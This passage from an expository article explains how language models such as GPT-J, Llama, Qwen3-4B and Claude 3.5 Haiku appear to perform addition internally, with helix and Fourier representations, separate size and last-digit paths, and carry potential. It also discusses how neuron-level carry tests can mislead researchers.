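The last digit is wrong even though no carry ever enters the units column, which suggests that the errors are not simply failures to carry. A researcher who counted only wrong answers would miss this and see a double dissociation between carrying and base addition.

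Removing a neuron that responds to a range of answers can produce errors that look more convincingly like a dropped carry. For example, a neuron for answers from 80 to 89 is active on 27 + 58 = 85, which has a carry, but not on 27 + 51 = 78, which doesn't. Without that neuron, the network might well answer 75 to the first problem, which is the correct answer minus the carried ten. But the neuron is also active on 31 + 52 = 83, which has no carry, so it doesn't detect carries.

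### Adding numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters that gets 80% of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right. They found that GPT-J represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of different periods. The representation of a number a is a linear function of

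a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the circle with period T, the number a has an angle of 360a/T degrees, so the network can add two numbers by adding their angles, without using columns or a carry. With a period of 100, 27 is at 97.2° and 58 is at 208.8°. The total is 306°, which is the angle for 85. With a period of 10, the angles are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the angle for numbers ending in 5.

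The circle with period 100 could in principle identify the answer by itself, but 85 and 86 are only 3.6° apart on it. The shorter periods help to separate neighbouring numbers. As a simple model, suppose the network scores a candidate answer that is d away from the correct one by adding up cos(2πd/T) for the four periods:

| Distance from the correct answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 |
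| 5 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 3.81 |

The strongest competing answers differ from the correct one by 10, because only the longest period distinguishes them from it. GPT-J's mistakes fit this well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

A missing carry also makes an answer 10 too low. If a researcher disturbed the period-100 circle and tested only questions with a carry from the units, answers such as 27 + 58 = 75 would suggest that the intervention had removed the carry. The researcher can check by testing questions without a carry. A network that has only lost a carry should still get 27 + 51 = 78 right, while one with a damaged circle might answer 68.

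Kantamneni and Tegmark support their account with interventions on GPT-J. They replaced the inputs of about 1% of its neurons with fitted combinations of waves and set all the other neurons to their averages. This recovered most of the performance that the 1% give with their real inputs. But they could not isolate the step that combines the angles. Their fit for the sum was also considerably worse in Llama-3.1-8B, and they suspect that this model relies more on other algorithms.

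*Arithmetic in the Wild* traces more of this step in Llama. On questions about months, swapping activity along learned directions could reliably change either input just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the input month fell by about 80 points, but swaps could now change the answer. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs. The pattern for ordinary addition was similar, though swapping the inputs worked less well.

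The 28 addition neurons in this MLP fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the directions in the residual stream that encode its own period. On 18 + 4, the outputs of the neurons in a group add up to a vector that points to the angle for 22. Two neurons have a period of 2 and distinguish odd sums from even ones. Removing just these two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

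These 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Accuracy is 86% with only these neurons and 24% without them. But the threshold of 0.4 on output weights probably left out others. The sum depends on only 16 directions in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so a neuron with random output weights would score about √(16/4096), or 0.06. The threshold excludes a neuron that scores 0.3, even though it writes to these directions about five times as strongly as chance would predict. The researchers think the missing neurons, which seem to handle size, probably have longer periods.

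A carry test would flag some of the 28 neurons for the wrong reason. The period-10 neurons follow the last digit, like the invented wave neuron. Even the odd-even neurons would respond slightly differently to questions with and without a carry, because the units digits have an odd sum in 44% of questions with a carry and 55% of those without. With a few thousand questions, this difference would be highly significant, and a neuron that detects odd sums would look like one that signals the absence of a carry.

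### A rough size and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a third method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, and another computes its last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported a similar split, in which MLP layers mainly approximated the size of the answer and attention layers mainly computed remainders.

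Suppose that for 36 + 59, the first path estimates the answer at about 92, and the second computes from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. This works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, without the network computing whether the units column carries.

The last-digit path in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes something like a lookup table, with a feature that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. (A feature here is a unit in a more interpretable replacement for the model's MLPs, not a neuron.) This feature would get an excellent score on a carry test, because 6 + 9 always carries and the feature would never be active when the units don't carry. Ignoring order, 25 of the 55 pairs of units digits carry, so a full lookup table would contain 25 entries for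 carrying pairs. Testing each pair separately would distinguish these entries from a carry neuron, because each entry responds to only one pair and a carry neuron should respond to all 25.

The size path can pass a stricter test. Copying a carry from 27 + 58 into 27 + 51 should turn 78 into 88. But suppose the swapped component instead holds the rough size of the answer. The network then has an estimate of about 85 and a last digit of 8, and the nearest number that fits is again 88. A second source with the same answer but no carry separates the two explanations:

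| What the swapped component holds | Source 27 + 58 | Source 31 + 54 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry from the units | 88 | 78 |
| The rough size of the answer | 88 | 88 |
| The last digit of the answer | 75 | 75 |
| The whole answer | 85 | 85 |

The three accounts overlap, and a model could combine them. Arora and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the kinds of features found in Claude, and their last-digit neurons would fit any of the three. They also found a neuron for odd sums and one for sums not divisible by 5, as we would expect from periods of 2 and 5.

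An experiment on a related model, Llama 3 8B, gives some evidence against the simplest two-path method. When Baeumel and colleagues used a swap to change the last digit of 347 + 231 = 578 to 2, the model mostly moved towards 572, although the nearest number to 578 that ends in 2 is 582. It therefore seems to store the tens digit more precisely than a rough estimate would.

### Networks with a carry, or something like one

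Small networks can learn a carry step, as Quirke and colleagues' patching results show for addition. Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict between the carry in their multiplication network and the accounts of larger models. They point out that large language models' training data never required systematic carrying, while their own model trained only on multiplication, in a format that helped. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it because their model is also much smaller.

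A network could also have a quantity that resembles a carry but isn't a yes-or-no value. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They define a column's "carry potential" as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the hundreds column of 445 + 555, Φ is 9/10 + 10/100 = 1.00, so there is a carry of 1. For 444 + 555, it is 0.99, so there is none.

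Among questions with the same column sum, the model's final activations were ordered roughly by Φ, with no sharp break between carry and no carry. Errors were concentrated in the gaps between the main clusters. Wen and colleagues propose that the model makes a noisy estimate of Φ and then rounds it down, so it makes mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number.

If the network represents carries with the continuous variable Φ, the result of a carry test would depend on which questions it used. Comparing questions with Φ = 0.2 and Φ = 1.5 would reveal a large difference, and a researcher would probably call it a carry signal. Comparing 444 + 555 with 445 + 555 would reveal almost no difference, and the researcher might conclude that the network doesn't represent carries in cascades, even though both comparisons measure the same variable. The evidence for Φ comes mainly from how the activations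 are arranged, so it is weaker than the patching evidence that the small addition models treat the carry as a step.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that many errors in other language models occur at "close carries", which affect about 20% of columns. A simple model with a fixed chance of error at each close carry and none elsewhere often reproduces the pattern of mistakes, though not for every language model. In the sum of two long random numbers, Φ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 in about 19% of columns, so the two papers may be describing the same difficulty.

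### Are the patterns pieces of digits?

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that pattern neurons and digit-by-digit addition may be two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that responds to answers with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 responds to answers ending in 4 or 9, so it could be part of a circuit for the units digit. A neuron that responds to answers from 200 to 290 could be part of a circuit for the hundreds digit.

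Baeumel and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit position in each of ten layers of Llama 3 8B and plotted their activations against the digits. Many of the neurons showed simple patterns, which usually fit the digit position. For example, one neuron in the units set responded to even answers, and one in the hundreds set responded to answers from 900 to 999. They describe the analysis as small and preliminary.

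Questions without carries, like those used to select the neurons, can't show whether a neuron detects the range of the answer or adds the hundreds digits. Without a carry, an answer lies between 900 and 999 exactly when the hundreds digits sum to 9, so both kinds of neuron would behave identically. Questions with carries can distinguish them. For example, the hundreds digits are 3 and 3 in both 347 + 352 = 699 and 347 + 354 = 701, but only the second has a carry. A neuron that only adds the hundreds digits should have the same activation on both questions, while a neuron for answers from 700 to 799 should be active only on the second.

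Neurons that respond to ranges not defined by a single digit would also be evidence against the digit view. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes a neuron that responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, a range that depends on both the hundreds and tens digits. Counting how many important neurons have such ranges would be more informative than individual examples.

### The same sums in words and code

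A neuron that is part of the model's method for adding should also be useful when the question is a word problem or a line of Python. One test uses the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found to matter in symbols, word problems and code alike. For each format, they used a gradient-based estimate to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then ranked the candidates by patching them individually. They searched only the later layers, at the last token before the answer.

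The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank in larger sets. For addition, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance once those neurons were drawn from the top 100 to 500 per layer.

They then took arithmetic problems that Llama-3-8B got right in one format but wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. When they drew the shared neurons from about the top 50 per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% for multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

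Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures came from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits for each format. The result shows that the later layers use much the same code for answers in all three formats. It is weaker evidence that the models calculate the answer in the same way, because the copied activations may simply contain the correct answer. This is more likely given that about 79% of the labels the shared addition neurons received on symbolic questions describe the answer, such as its range or remainder, while the rest describe the numbers being added.

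The study didn't test carries separately, but a carry test could use the same design. If a neuron flagged on 27 + 58 stops responding when the same sum appears in a word problem, it was probably reacting to how the question was written. If it still responds, it could be detecting the carry, the last digits or the total, because all three are the same in any format.
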